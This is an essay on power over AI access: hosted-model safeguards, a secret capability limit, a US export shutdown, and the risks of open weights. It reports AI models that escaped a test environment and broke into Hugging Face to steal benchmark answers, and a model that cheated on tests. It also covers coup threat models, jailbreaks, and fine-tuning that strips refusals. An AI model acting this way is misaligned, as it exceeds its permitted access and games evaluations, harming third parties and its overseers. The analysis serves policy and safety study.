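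Automating enforcement with a classifier protects users from a spiteful moderator but not from the company that trains the classifier. Hamilton discusses an argument by Jacob Sparks and Athmeya Jayaram, who think that rule by algorithm could reduce domination by removing human whims from the application of rules. But if a bank uses an algorithm to decide on loans, they argue, its customers must be able to challenge the decisions. Otherwise, the people who made the algorithm may merely be imposing their will through it.

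Some philosophers, including Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer, reject Pettit's distinction. They hold that claims about domination are really claims about how likely interference is, so a provider that is very unlikely to abuse its position poses little threat to freedom. But even on this view, a provider's good conduct today is weak evidence about the next ten years, because a company's owners, managers or government can change. The Stimson Center thinks that Anthropic meant well and that temporary restrictions on Mythos may have been right, but it considers them a dangerous precedent that less friendly companies could exploit to control who may use AI and what answers they get.

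Pettit's supporters also face a problem. A community could regulate its members' lives in the smallest detail under rules that nobody can bend, leaving them free of arbitrary power but with hardly any choice. A fully accountable provider could likewise refuse far too many requests. Ending domination would give users a say in the rules, or at least rules they can rely on, but not necessarily a useful model.

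### The model that users never see

Besides its power over individual users, the provider has access to the model without the restrictions it imposes on everybody else. Without its safeguards, Mythos 5 is far better at writing exploits than the weaker model that handles many blocked requests. People inside a company who have unrestricted access to such a model can do things that the company prevents its customers from doing. A company that publishes its weights gives up most of this advantage on the day of release, but one that hosts a restricted version keeps it.

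*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, considers an extreme case of this. Anyone who wanted to seize a country has so far needed the cooperation of many people, such as soldiers and officials, who could refuse. If AI systems could do their work, a small group could manage without them, and an important check on power would disappear. One of the paper's three risk factors is exclusive access, in which a few people, such as the leaders of an AI company or a head of state, have sole use of systems that outperform human experts in fields such as weapons development, strategy, persuasion and hacking.

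A group with far better hacking abilities than anyone else might not need many weapons to seize power. Coups have succeeded with small forces when the plotters kept the rest of the army from intervening. Once armies rely on autonomous systems, the group could disable some of these systems and take over others, and nobody else would have AI good enough to stop it.

This is a forecast, and some of its conditions don't hold yet. Armies would have to depend heavily on autonomous weapons, and the group would need a lead long enough to carry out its plan. Such a lead looks hard to keep, since open-weight models are only about three months behind the proprietary frontier. But outsiders can only measure the lead of models they know about, and AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* notes that the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini each spend months in internal use before release. In *AI Behind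 Closed Doors* (2025), researchers from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research and elsewhere expect companies to have growing reasons to taper off public releases as they race to build artificial general intelligence first, which would lengthen the hidden lead.

Safeguards that apply only at release do nothing about this. Testing before release is enough for most products, but an AI model can cause trouble before anyone outside the company has heard of it. Toh (2026), in *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI*, a paper for the Brennan Center for Justice, an American law and policy institute, argues that safeguards must also address risky uses of advanced models out of public view. Some American conservatives have reached a similar conclusion. Under an executive order of 2 June 2026, the US government may test powerful new models for up to 30 days before their developers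 plan to release them to other trusted partners. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to President Trump, objects that the review is tied to a planned release, and wants companies to disclose any system at least as capable as their best, whatever its stage of development. Senator Banks's office (2026) cites recent incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic to make the same point, some of which involved models that the companies used only internally.

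### Contracts and commercial interest

Defenders of hosting can reply that the law already limits what a provider may do to its customers, and this is true for large customers. A bank can negotiate notice before suspension, limits on the use of its data, and damages if the provider breaks the agreement. Because the provider would have to pay for interfering, it cannot do so with impunity.

Ordinary subscribers accept standard terms, and even business customers have less protection than their contracts suggest. Anthropic's 30-day retention rule, for example, overrode earlier promises to keep no data. A provider can also justify almost any refusal as a safety measure, and a customer who suspects a pretext would need the provider's logs and classifier settings to prove it. Human rights law adds little protection. Marciniak notes that the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights binds EU institutions,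 and member states when they implement EU law, but people can't bring a Charter claim against every decision of a private business. More specific laws on data protection and AI do apply to companies. No contract with a customer could have stopped the US government from imposing the export controls that led Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026.

A second reply is that commercial interest restrains providers. They earn money by answering requests, so they have a reason to refuse as few as possible and to avoid scandal. Fable 5's hidden switching ended quickly, which suggests that complaints from users can work. But self-interest protects people roughly in proportion to their value to the company. It does little for a researcher whose work helps a competitor, or for a group too small to affect revenue, and it can work against users when defying a government would hurt the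 company more than losing them. It would also protect users less if companies gained more from using their best models in-house than from selling access.

Even when commercial interest gives the provider a reason to behave well, it doesn't reduce the provider's ability to behave badly. Pettit's remedy is to reduce the master's power, and a master who is kind out of self-interest has as much power as before.

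### Competition

Competition is a better reply than the other two because a provider has less power over users who can leave. Adam Smith observed that a tradesman with a hundred or a thousand customers owes something to all of them but depends absolutely on none. He saw markets as an escape from feudal dependence. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) draws on the same history to warn that keeping the most capable models behind paywalls could create "digital feudalism".

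Taylor generalises Smith's idea, claiming that competition protects people from arbitrary power much as the rule of law does. The Anaconda Copper Mining Company, by contrast, dominated the labour market of Butte, Montana. Workers with no other employer to turn to had to put up with its managers' whims, and in such a market even a decent wage depends on the employer's goodwill. Taylor's later book, *Exit Left* (2017), adds that markets don't stay competitive by themselves, so the state has to promote competition and give people the resources to leave.

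Competition protects users when several providers offer equally good models, set their own rules and make switching easy. It doesn't protect them when only one model can do the job, as in the months before rivals catch up, or when switching would mean rebuilding a business. Competition can also be illusory because, as Marciniak points out, models from different companies may run on the same cloud service or depend on the same chip supplier.

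Competition doesn't protect users at all when all the leading providers adopt the same rule. Pettit made this point about nineteenth-century employers, who could jointly blacklist a worker who displeased them. A worker could leave any one employer, but not all of them. Companies don't need a formal agreement for this to happen. Taylor cites American hospitals that hold down nurses' pay through "wage standardization", which may be tacit.

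Independent rules shut fewer legitimate customers out of every provider, but they let more attackers through. Suppose that four providers offer equally good models, and that each wrongly refuses 1 legitimate customer in 10 and stops 9 attackers in 10. If they decide independently, all four will refuse only 1 legitimate customer in 10,000, but about 34 per cent of attackers who try all four will get through somewhere (1 − 0.9⁴). If they share one rule, they will all refuse the same 1 legitimate customer in 10, and only 10 per cent of attackers will get through. Real providers fall in between, because they look for similar warning signs.

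Competition therefore protects honest users in the same way that it helps attackers. An honest scientist whom Anthropic had banned by mistake would need to find a more permissive model, as the virology platform's operator did. After Anthropic banned that platform, it informed other AI companies, which is sensible when the customer is trying to make a virus more transmissible. But if the companies began to use the same channel against people who had merely annoyed one of them, it would become an effective blacklist.

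A government can impose one rule on all providers even when they would prefer to differ. According to the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, President Trump has taken control of the release of powerful new models without explicit authority from Congress, and now determines the standards they must meet, who gets early access and when the public may use them. The think tank considers this, in effect, a licensing regime. The rule was not public when Conner (2026) wrote about it in October in *The Many Open Questions*, so outsiders could not even tell which models it covered. Customers who switch between American providers remain subject to the same decisions. Their remaining option is a foreign provider, and the Stimson Center expects that some countries, having seen Washington cut off foreign users in June, may turn to Chinese AI.

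## What happened to legitimate users when these controls were applied in 2026?

On three occasions in June and July 2026, Anthropic's controls hurt customers who had done nothing wrong. Anthropic secretly weakened Fable 5's answers to some AI researchers, and under a government order it withdrew the model from everyone three days after launch. A month later, safeguards on Anthropic's models blocked a company investigating a break-in on its own servers.

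### Weaker answers without notice

Users could see most of Fable 5's new safeguards, but one paragraph of the 319-page system card described one that Anthropic would keep hidden. The programmer Willison (2026) quoted the paragraph in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* on 10 June, the day after the launch. The hidden safeguard covered work on the most advanced large language models, such as designing AI chips or the systems that spread training across many machines. Fable 5 would still answer these requests, but Anthropic would make the answers worse without telling the user.

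The techniques included rewriting the user's prompt, adding a steering vector (a pattern of numbers that pushes the model's internal activity in a chosen direction), and applying a small set of extra trained weights. Anthropic later disclosed that early prototypes had caused repeated reasoning failures in the model, though it launched a later version. The Stimson Center described the episode as a secret switch to a weaker model for suspected distillation, but the original system card doesn't support this. Anthropic told users about its measures against distillation from the start, and the hidden safeguard didn't use a second model at first.

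Anthropic expected the safeguard to affect about 0.03 per cent of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1 per cent of organisations. Those affected would have been doing the kind of work that could produce a competitor to Claude.

Anthropic said it feared that Claude would help other developers build systems as risky as its own without comparable safeguards, though it admitted it was unsure how severe this risk was. Its terms already banned customers from using Claude to develop competing models, and it wanted a technical barrier against the companies most willing to break that rule. But training a rival model isn't misuse in the way that a cyberattack or building a biological weapon is, and the barrier also protects Anthropic's business. Outsiders can't tell how much each motive counted, because both would have led to the same safeguard.

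Anthropic had a separate reason for secrecy. A user who can see that a classifier has stopped a request can reword it until the notice disappears, and learn where the limits lie. A visible safeguard therefore has to withstand probing, which takes time to get right and usually means stopping some harmless requests as a margin of safety. A hidden safeguard can be narrower because users can't tell when it has acted. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, reproduced a statement in which Anthropic said secrecy had let it ship quickly with very few false positives.

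That reasoning leaves out how much more a hidden false positive harms the user than a visible one. A refusal wastes the user's time, but a secretly weakened answer may lead them to a false conclusion. If a university group asks Fable 5 to write code for a cheaper way of training models and the code performs badly, the group may abandon a good idea without suspecting that the model had weakened the code.

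Objections came within hours, and not only from Anthropic's usual critics. Goldman (2026) collected several in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*. Nathan Lambert, a researcher on open models, called it appalling to lose access to the best models "in an under the table fashion". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on technology policy, thought the policy supported the claim that AI companies use safety as an excuse for monopoly. Jeremy Howard, who heads the non-profit research group Fast AI, objected that Anthropic would widen its lead by using its best model for frontier research while sabotaging others who tried to do the same. Behnam Neyshabur, who used to co-lead Anthropic's effort to build an AI scientist, warned that the policy would also hurt medical researchers who develop their own AI.

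Anthropic almost immediately agreed to make the restriction visible, but kept it in place. A spokesperson told Goldman that the company had "made the wrong tradeoff" and apologised, and by 11 June it had revised the system card. Requests that triggered the safeguard would now go visibly to Opus 4.8, and API developers would receive a reason for each refusal. The spokesperson warned that the change might cause more false positives while Anthropic refined the classifiers. Willison welcomed the end of the secrecy but would have preferred Anthropic to drop this category of refusals entirely.

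While the safeguard was hidden, affected users had no recourse because they couldn't appeal a decision they didn't know about. Public protest worked instead, because Anthropic had published the paragraph people were protesting against. Without that disclosure, users would have had only their suspicions. Earlier in the year, developers had complained that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, performed worse after the company quietly changed it.

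### The June shutdown

At 5:21 p.m. Washington time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a directive from the US government, issued under its export control powers, that barred all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The ban applied both abroad and in the United States, and it included Anthropic's own foreign employees. According to *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a guide for companies by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, this was the first known use of US export controls against a particular frontier model on national security grounds.

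The order did not cover US citizens, but Anthropic cut them off too because the order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. A provider may know where a customer is connecting from and who pays the bill, but neither shows citizenship.

A further difficulty for business customers was that a company may not know which of its programs use the model. Under US export law, giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the country can count as an export. Greenberg Traurig warned that a company could therefore break the rules if an internal tool passed a foreign employee's request to Fable 5 in the background. Some software also switches to a provider's newest model automatically, so a business could have started using Fable 5 during its three days on sale without deciding to.

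If Anthropic had held proof of every user's nationality, it could have kept serving Americans. Orders like this one give providers a reason to collect more information about their customers. That would make the next shutdown narrower, but providers would also know more about everyone, including people no order ever affects.

The government explained its order only briefly, citing national security. *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) reported that officials feared users could bypass the safeguards. That fear was reasonable in principle, since a broad enough jailbreak would have given hostile states the hacking abilities of Mythos 5. Two days after the order, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) reported that a senior official also blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in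 responding to the reported vulnerabilities, which the official said had damaged the government's trust. The company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had resisted requests to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily, according to a Politico report cited in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). The official's complaint suggests that the government was judging the company's willingness to act on a warning as well as the jailbreak.

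In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), published the same day, Anthropic complained that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern and that officials had provided only verbal evidence. As Anthropic understood it, the jailbreak technique amounted to asking Fable 5 to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. A demonstration it reviewed found a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known. Anthropic argued that a narrow jailbreak could not justify recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people, and that applying the same standard to every company would stop nearly all new releases of frontier models. It did not object to the government having the power to block unsafe models, but it wanted that power to rest on a statute and a transparent process.

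Later tests supported Anthropic on the narrower question. Anthropic found that Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all identify the vulnerabilities in the Amazon researchers' report. A foreign national who had lost access to Fable 5 could therefore get the same help from other models, including Kimi K2.7, which was outside the reach of the American order. Anthropic also reported that researchers at the Commerce Department's own Center for AI Standards and Innovation had tested its safeguards from before and after the order and found both extraordinarily strong.

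These results don't settle whether the government was right to worry. A technique that exposes a few simple flaws might expose worse ones when more skilled people use it, and on 12 June nobody had yet tested its limits. Most of the public evidence on the jailbreak also comes from Anthropic, which had a strong incentive to call it minor. Restricting access by nationality is harder to defend, because nationality is a poor guide to who will misuse a model. If Anthropic had been able to follow the order exactly, an American criminal would have kept full access while a French hospital's security team lost it.

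The government restored access to the models in stages. On 26 June, the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote to Anthropic that it could release Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners". According to Bove, these were over 100 US-based companies and federal agencies, whereas about 200 firms had been using Mythos models earlier in the month through Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for organisations that defend critical software. Fable 5 remained barred. American officials had promised to lift the restrictions once Anthropic met their security concerns, but Wingrove and Metz could not establish what that required.

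On 30 June, the Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models after reviewing the security concerns (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide the next day, nearly three weeks after withdrawing it. Foreign members of Project Glasswing waited longer for Mythos 5 because Anthropic was still negotiating with the government over their access.

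Anthropic announced several commitments to the government along with the return of the models:

- It would give designated officials early access to models that advance abilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, so that the officials could test both before a broad release.
- It would notify the government quickly of significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and share its threat reports before publishing them.
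- It would assign staff and a large amount of computing power to joint research.
- It would work with officials and other companies towards a voluntary security standard for the industry.

It is unclear whether the government lifted the controls in exchange for these measures. Anthropic described them as a mixture of existing work and new proposals. But it was negotiating with a government that had just shut down its best products, while preparing to sell shares to the public. Bove points out that the risk of another shutdown would have created uncertainty around the sale. Anthropic also worked with officials on its new classifier against the reported jailbreak, and legitimate users still faced the extra false alarms after the models returned.

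None of the four commitments gave customers notice of a future suspension or a way to contest one, although Anthropic called for regulation with a durable and transparent process. During the shutdown, customers could use Opus 4.8, which the order did not affect, or switch to another company. However, at the administration's request, OpenAI at first limited its new GPT-5.6 to government-approved partners.

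The order also came during an older dispute between Anthropic and the Defense Department, which had declared the company a supply-chain risk in March after Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare. Neither Bove nor Wingrove and Metz report evidence that this dispute prompted the export controls, and the controls ended within weeks while the dispute continued, which is some evidence that it didn't. But when a government issues an order without detailed reasons, the people affected can't rule out an improper motive.

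### A break-in that hosted models would not examine

In July, the customer was Hugging Face, the model-sharing website. An AI agent broke into its systems in what Fortune (2026) called the first significant autonomous AI hack. It got in through a malicious dataset, stole credentials and moved through several internal computer clusters over a weekend. Hugging Face found no tampering with the public models on its site.

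Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure*, published on 16 July 2026, describes the company's investigation of an attack whose log contained more than 17,000 events. The security team wanted to use AI to reconstruct the timeline, find out which credentials the intruder had touched and separate real damage from decoys. The team first tried frontier models through commercial APIs, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests, which contained large quantities of real attack commands and exploit code. Hugging Face did not name the providers, but Fortune later identified the models as Anthropic's.

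The team then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai (also known as Zhipu), on Hugging Face's own infrastructure. The analysis took hours instead of the days such work usually takes. Running the model in-house also kept the attacker's data, and the stolen credentials it referenced, inside the company.

The general safety reason for the refusals is easy to accept, since a criminal might submit the same commands. Hugging Face concluded that the safeguards "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker", but said it was not arguing against safety measures on hosted models. It advised defenders to choose and vet a capable model they can run themselves before they need it.

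The attacker faced no such obstacle. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that the attacker was a combination of its own models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype. OpenAI had been running them on ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability, with reduced refusals and without the classifiers it uses in public products, to measure the most they could do. The models found a previously unknown flaw in Artifactory, a program through which the test environment downloaded software packages, and used it to reach the internet. They then broke into Hugging Face to get the answers to the test.

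OpenAI took several days to realise that it had caused the incident. When Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July, OpenAI contacted the company to ask whether it was affected, according to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026). On 20 July, OpenAI asked for help revoking some stolen credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already revoked them. OpenAI realised only then that the two companies were dealing with the same break-in.

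Nobody at OpenAI meant to attack Hugging Face, so this was an accident, not misuse. But it reverses the usual argument for hosting, that the provider's controls keep dangerous abilities away from attackers. OpenAI had switched off its own safeguards for an internal test, while Hugging Face was subject to another provider's full safeguards.

Hugging Face could complain to the providers concerned, and it did send them feedback. It could also use a different model, which solved the immediate problem. Afterwards, OpenAI admitted Hugging Face to its programme of trusted access for cybersecurity, which lets approved defenders use abilities that it restricts for others. This was useful, but it was OpenAI's models that had broken in, and a different company's models that had refused to help. By then Hugging Face had already contained the attack and begun its investigation without help from either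 company.

The refusals probably did Hugging Face little damage, though it did not report how much time it lost. It had the staff and hardware to run large models itself. A hospital or small manufacturer in the same position might have neither, and would then have to examine the logs by hand while the attacker still had its passwords.

### Error, choice and compulsion

These harms had different causes, and most had more than one:

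| Harm | Filter's error | Provider's choice | Outside compulsion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secretly weakened answers | Possibly some, if the safeguard caught unrelated research | Anthropic chose both the target and the secrecy | None |
| Loss of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | None | Anthropic had no nationality checks, so it cut off Americans too | The US directive |
| More false alarms in routine coding after the return | The new classifier's mistakes | Anthropic accepted them to block the reported technique | The models could not return until the government agreed |
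| Refusal to analyse Hugging Face's logs | The safeguards treated a victim like an attacker | The provider set a cautious threshold | None |

Hugging Face's case comes closest to plain error, since no provider wants to turn away the victim of a break-in. But a better classifier might not have helped much, because the commands alone would not have shown whose servers they came from. OpenMined's *Hugging Face had to leave the commercial APIs* attributes the refusal to the provider's inability to check who was asking, where the logs came from and what the analysis was for. OpenMined, a non-profit that develops tools for controlled sharing of data, proposes letting customers attach verifiable proof of these facts to a request, so that the provider could make a narrow exception. The proposal would promote OpenMined's own technology, and no provider has shown that it would work during an attack,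 but OpenMined's explanation of the refusal fits the facts.

The harm from the hidden safeguard came mainly from a choice Anthropic made. Better accuracy would have spared some bystanders, but the people Anthropic meant to affect would still have received bad answers without knowing it. The remedy was to notify users, which Anthropic could do within days because nobody else had to agree. The remaining harm is that Anthropic may decide who gets help building competing models. That is also Anthropic's choice, and a customer's protection against it is a rival provider with a different policy.

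Neither remedy would have done much against the directive. Anthropic could have improved its relations with the government, and perhaps avoided the charge of recklessness, but it could not lawfully have kept serving foreign nationals once the order arrived. Its customers had no contract with the Commerce Department and no part in the talks. A law would have protected them better if it required the government to publish its reasons, limit the order to what the evidence supported, and answer to a court or another independent body. Such a law could still let the government suspend access immediately, just as a provider needs to be able to ban an attacker before anyone reviews the ban.

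Hugging Face faced none of these risks with its copy of GLM-5.2 because it ran the model on its own servers, where no provider's classifier screened its requests and Z.ai could not weaken the answers. A government could make using the model illegal, but it could not switch off the copy. OpenMined notes reports that the Trump administration was considering restrictions on Chinese open-weight models. Providers and governments would have been just as unable to screen, weaken or switch off an attacker's copy.

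## Does publishing the weights disperse power, and at what cost?

When a developer publishes a model's weights, it can no longer revoke access, monitor use or update safeguards for anyone who downloads them. This frees honest users from the developer's discretion, but it also lets attackers escape the developer's safeguards.

### What a downloader gains

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) lists several benefits of open-weight models in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026. An organisation can run such a model privately, without sending data to the developer, and adapt it to its own work. It can also depend on the model as a base that no provider can change or retire.

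Providers of hosted models can promise the same things, but their customers have to trust these assurances, which AI Frontiers calls "parchment guarantees". A company that runs its own copy doesn't need them, because its data never leaves its servers. The developer's later owners may also regret the release, and a government may object to it, but neither can switch off the copies. This worries security officials, but it also makes publication a reliable way to disperse power.

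AI Frontiers reports that by August 2025 developers had shared more than 38,000 modified versions of Mistral's models, 140,000 of Meta's Llama and 160,000 of Alibaba's Qwen. Some of this work serves people whom a commercial provider might ignore. Mozilla describes farmers in East Africa who photograph a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis without a signal, because the model is small enough to run on the phone.

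Open weights also benefit people who never download them, because a provider that refuses too many requests or charges too much may lose customers to an open-weight model. In September 2026, Mozilla put the price of the best open model at 60 per cent of the leading closed model's, with a slightly lower score. Hugging Face used an open model when hosted ones refused to examine a break-in at the company. But this competition protects users only for tasks that an open model can do.

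### What stays in a few hands

Someone who downloads a model gets a copy of it but not the means to make the next one. Training a leading model takes huge numbers of specialised chips. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that 72 per cent of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States since 2022, and about 10 per cent to China.

Countries without chips cannot train such models, however good their universities or national strategies. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, cites a 2024 count in which only 30 countries had public cloud regions offering graphics processors. China and the United States together had 49 of the 101 regions. Gomes, who advises the government of Brazil's Federal District, sees open weights as one of the main ways for poorer countries to get AI that they can run and adapt themselves. These countries still depend on what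 American and Chinese companies choose to publish.

Running the largest models is also expensive, as the $200,000 bill for Llama 3.1 405B showed. Models small enough for consumer graphics cards match the frontier within a year, according to a 2025 finding listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. A company with its own servers may therefore be a few months behind the best hosted models, while a person with a good home computer may be up to a year behind. Anyone who can't afford the hardware for the largest open models has to rent them from a host, on the host's terms. Renting is getting cheaper, but Gomes points out that a country buying cheap AI through a foreign company's API has only exchanged dependence on hardware for dependence on a platform.

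Developers also decide whether to publish the weights of their next model. Meta, long the best-known American advocate of open models, delayed its largest one in 2025, citing new safety concerns, according to AI Frontiers. According to data from Epoch AI, Meta's Muse Spark, released in April 2026, is available only through an API, and Alibaba publishes some Qwen models but offers others only as hosted services. Amazon, by contrast, published the weights of its Ergo model on 1 December 2026. People who build on an open-weight model can keep using it indefinitely, but they have no right to the weights of its successor.

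Publishing weights disperses power over existing models, but power over future models stays with whoever can train them. The best open weights come from a small number of companies, most of them Chinese. Raschka calculated that on 3 December, Ergo, the leading American open-weight model, was 177 days behind the frontier, almost twice as far behind as Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot. A European firm that adopts Kimi to escape American providers would lose its next upgrade if Moonshot changed its strategy or the Chinese government told it to stop publishing.

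### Why a release cannot be undone

The Chinese company Z.ai and Concordia AI, a social enterprise working on AI safety, published guidance in 2026 on managing the risks of open models. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) note that a developer can publish the weights of a hosted model at any time but can never withdraw them afterwards.

This asymmetry gives a developer that is unsure how dangerous its model is a reason to wait. If it publishes the weights at once and then finds the model dangerous, it has no remedy, whereas hosting a harmless model for six months first delays publication by six months. During the delay, however, users remain subject to the provider's decisions, and waiting achieves little if a rival publishes an equivalent model.

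A licence doesn't restore the control a developer loses by publishing a model's weights. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) mentions allegations that Meta's open-weight models were used for Chinese military purposes, which Meta's licence expressly prohibited. A developer that can't see who is using its model will rarely know that somebody has broken the terms.

Safeguards inside the model are also weak. Developers usually train a model to refuse dangerous requests, but this leaves the underlying knowledge in place, and a little further training, known as fine-tuning, can undo the refusals. In 2024, Qi and colleagues did this for less than $0.20 on GPT-3.5 Turbo, a hosted model, through OpenAI's own fine-tuning service. Gomes cites this result, which is now dated, and concludes that restricting open weights would not fix this weakness. But OpenAI can screen the training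 data that customers submit and withdraw the service, while a company that has published its weights can do neither.

Once one person removes a published model's safeguards and posts the result, anyone can use the unprotected version. Suppose that 10,000 people download a model, and that each independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of doing this. The chance that no unprotected version appears is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 22,000. A provider that hosts its own model can block a jailbreak that becomes public, but nobody can block a modified model already on other people's computers.

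Tse and colleagues think the misuse risk from the largest open models comes mainly from well-resourced groups, because running and retraining these models takes expensive equipment and expertise. Those requirements are a real obstacle to a lone attacker, but they matter less as smaller models improve, and an attacker who finds an unprotected version doesn't need to retrain it.

Users can also damage safeguards by accident. Tse and colleagues report that fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data can weaken a model's refusals, and Özcan and colleagues add that standard tests often miss the change. A hospital that adapts an open model to its own records may therefore make the model less safe without knowing it.

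A safety test of the original model is therefore weak evidence about the safety of modified copies. Suppose a developer asks its model 1,000 dangerous questions and the model refuses 990. An attacker can remove those refusals, and the test reveals almost nothing about how good the answers would then be. The refusal rate is informative for a hosted model, because users get the model with its safeguards on. For an open model, the developer needs to know what the model can do after someone has spent time and money making it dangerous.

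### Testing for the worst case

Before OpenAI published its gpt-oss models in August 2025, it tried to find out how dangerous an attacker could make them. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), Wallace and colleagues trained gpt-oss to be as dangerous as they could, a method they called malicious fine-tuning. For biology, they trained it on tasks related to creating biological threats and gave it a web browser. For cybersecurity, they trained it on capture-the-flag challenges, in which the player has to break into a system to find a hidden piece of text.

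Wallace and colleagues compared the results with those of o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below its threshold for high risk in both fields. The modified gpt-oss did worse than o3, though the margin could be small. In *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, Zhang (2026) reports that the larger gpt-oss model came only 1.2 percentage points behind o3 on a test of practical laboratory knowledge and troubleshooting. The best models on that test scored within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts. Other open-weight models, including DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K2, did about as well as gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues concluded that publishing gpt-oss might slightly increase the biological abilities of open models without advancing them substantially.

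This was a much better test than counting refusals, but its conclusion depends on what others had already published. Every developer can reason that its model adds only a little to the existing stock, and if ten companies do so in turn, open models can become far more dangerous. The result also covers only what OpenAI's staff could achieve with mid-2025 methods, while an attacker can return to the same weights years later with better training methods and tools. Zhang quotes the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told the Canadian parliament in February 2026 that current tests can reveal that a system is dangerous but cannot prove that it is safe.

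Newer open-weight models are much better at hacking than gpt-oss was. In the summer of 2026, government testers at AISI ran Z.ai's GLM-5.2 on "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had released less than seven months earlier. The simulation had no defenders, so it shows less about the model's hacking ability than a real break-in would. Safeguards hardly hindered the testers. Another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, occasionally refused a task, and AISI got round this by asking again a few times.

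Open models were also cheaper to run. AISI paid about $85 for a long simulated attack with Opus 4.5, compared with an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Lower prices help defenders test their own systems as much as they help attackers.

In July, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 shortly before the company published its weights. Their *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) rated it well below the latest frontier models at hacking. In August, Z.ai released GLM-5.3, at first only to selected security partners, as Axios reported in *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Abdullahi wrote in *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* that the company had delayed publishing the weights while it finished its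 safety work.

That work seems to have made little difference. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) used simple techniques after the release to get past the model's safeguards in 64 to 100 per cent of simulated attempts. The same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but CAISI had also judged GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for cyber work. Fasano and colleagues likened its ability to build complete exploits to that of Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced five months earlier. In that time, the organisations with access to Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software.

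Epoch AI, a research institute, tested how fast an attacker could use GLM-5.3 against people who had not yet received a fix. Firefox's developers publish changes to its source code before the updated browser reaches users. In a controlled test, GLM-5.3 used the published security fixes to find the flaws and build working exploits for six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Users can do nothing about this kind of attack because the update isn't available yet. Software makers could shorten the delay between publishing a fix and shipping it, which would help against every attacker, whichever model they used.

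GLM-5.3 isn't reliable for every task. It succeeded at multistage attacks when the security company Irregular tested it, but broke its instructions in separate tests, as Pogorelec (2026) reported in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*. There is less evidence of how criminals have used open-weight models. Axios mentions that researchers at the company Dream found open-source AI agents behind an automated attack on Taiwan's government, but agent software can also run on hosted models, so the case doesn't show that the attack relied on open weights.

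### How long the lead lasts

The danger from publishing a model depends partly on the capability gap between open-weight and closed models. Most estimates of the gap come from scoring an open-weight model and finding how much earlier a closed model first reached the same score, though testers differ in what they score.

Raschka uses an index from the firm Artificial Analysis that keeps the same scale from year to year. Epoch AI uses its own combined index, and Mozilla measures the length of the tasks that models can complete. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* applies Epoch's approach to hacking alone. The government institutes run their own tests, which developers can't easily prepare for. Two of CAISI's results come from its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), and one comes from Digital Watch's report *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according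 to CAISI evaluation*.

| Source | Date in 2026 | What the tester scored | Open-weight model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, in Digital Watch | April | Overall ability | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI | May | Overall ability, average since January | The best at each time | 4 months |
| CAISI | July | Overall ability | GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
| CAISI | July | Hacking | GLM-5.2 | About 4 months |
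| AISI | July | 70 short hacking tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI | July | Simulated network attacks | GLM-5.2 | Almost 7 months |
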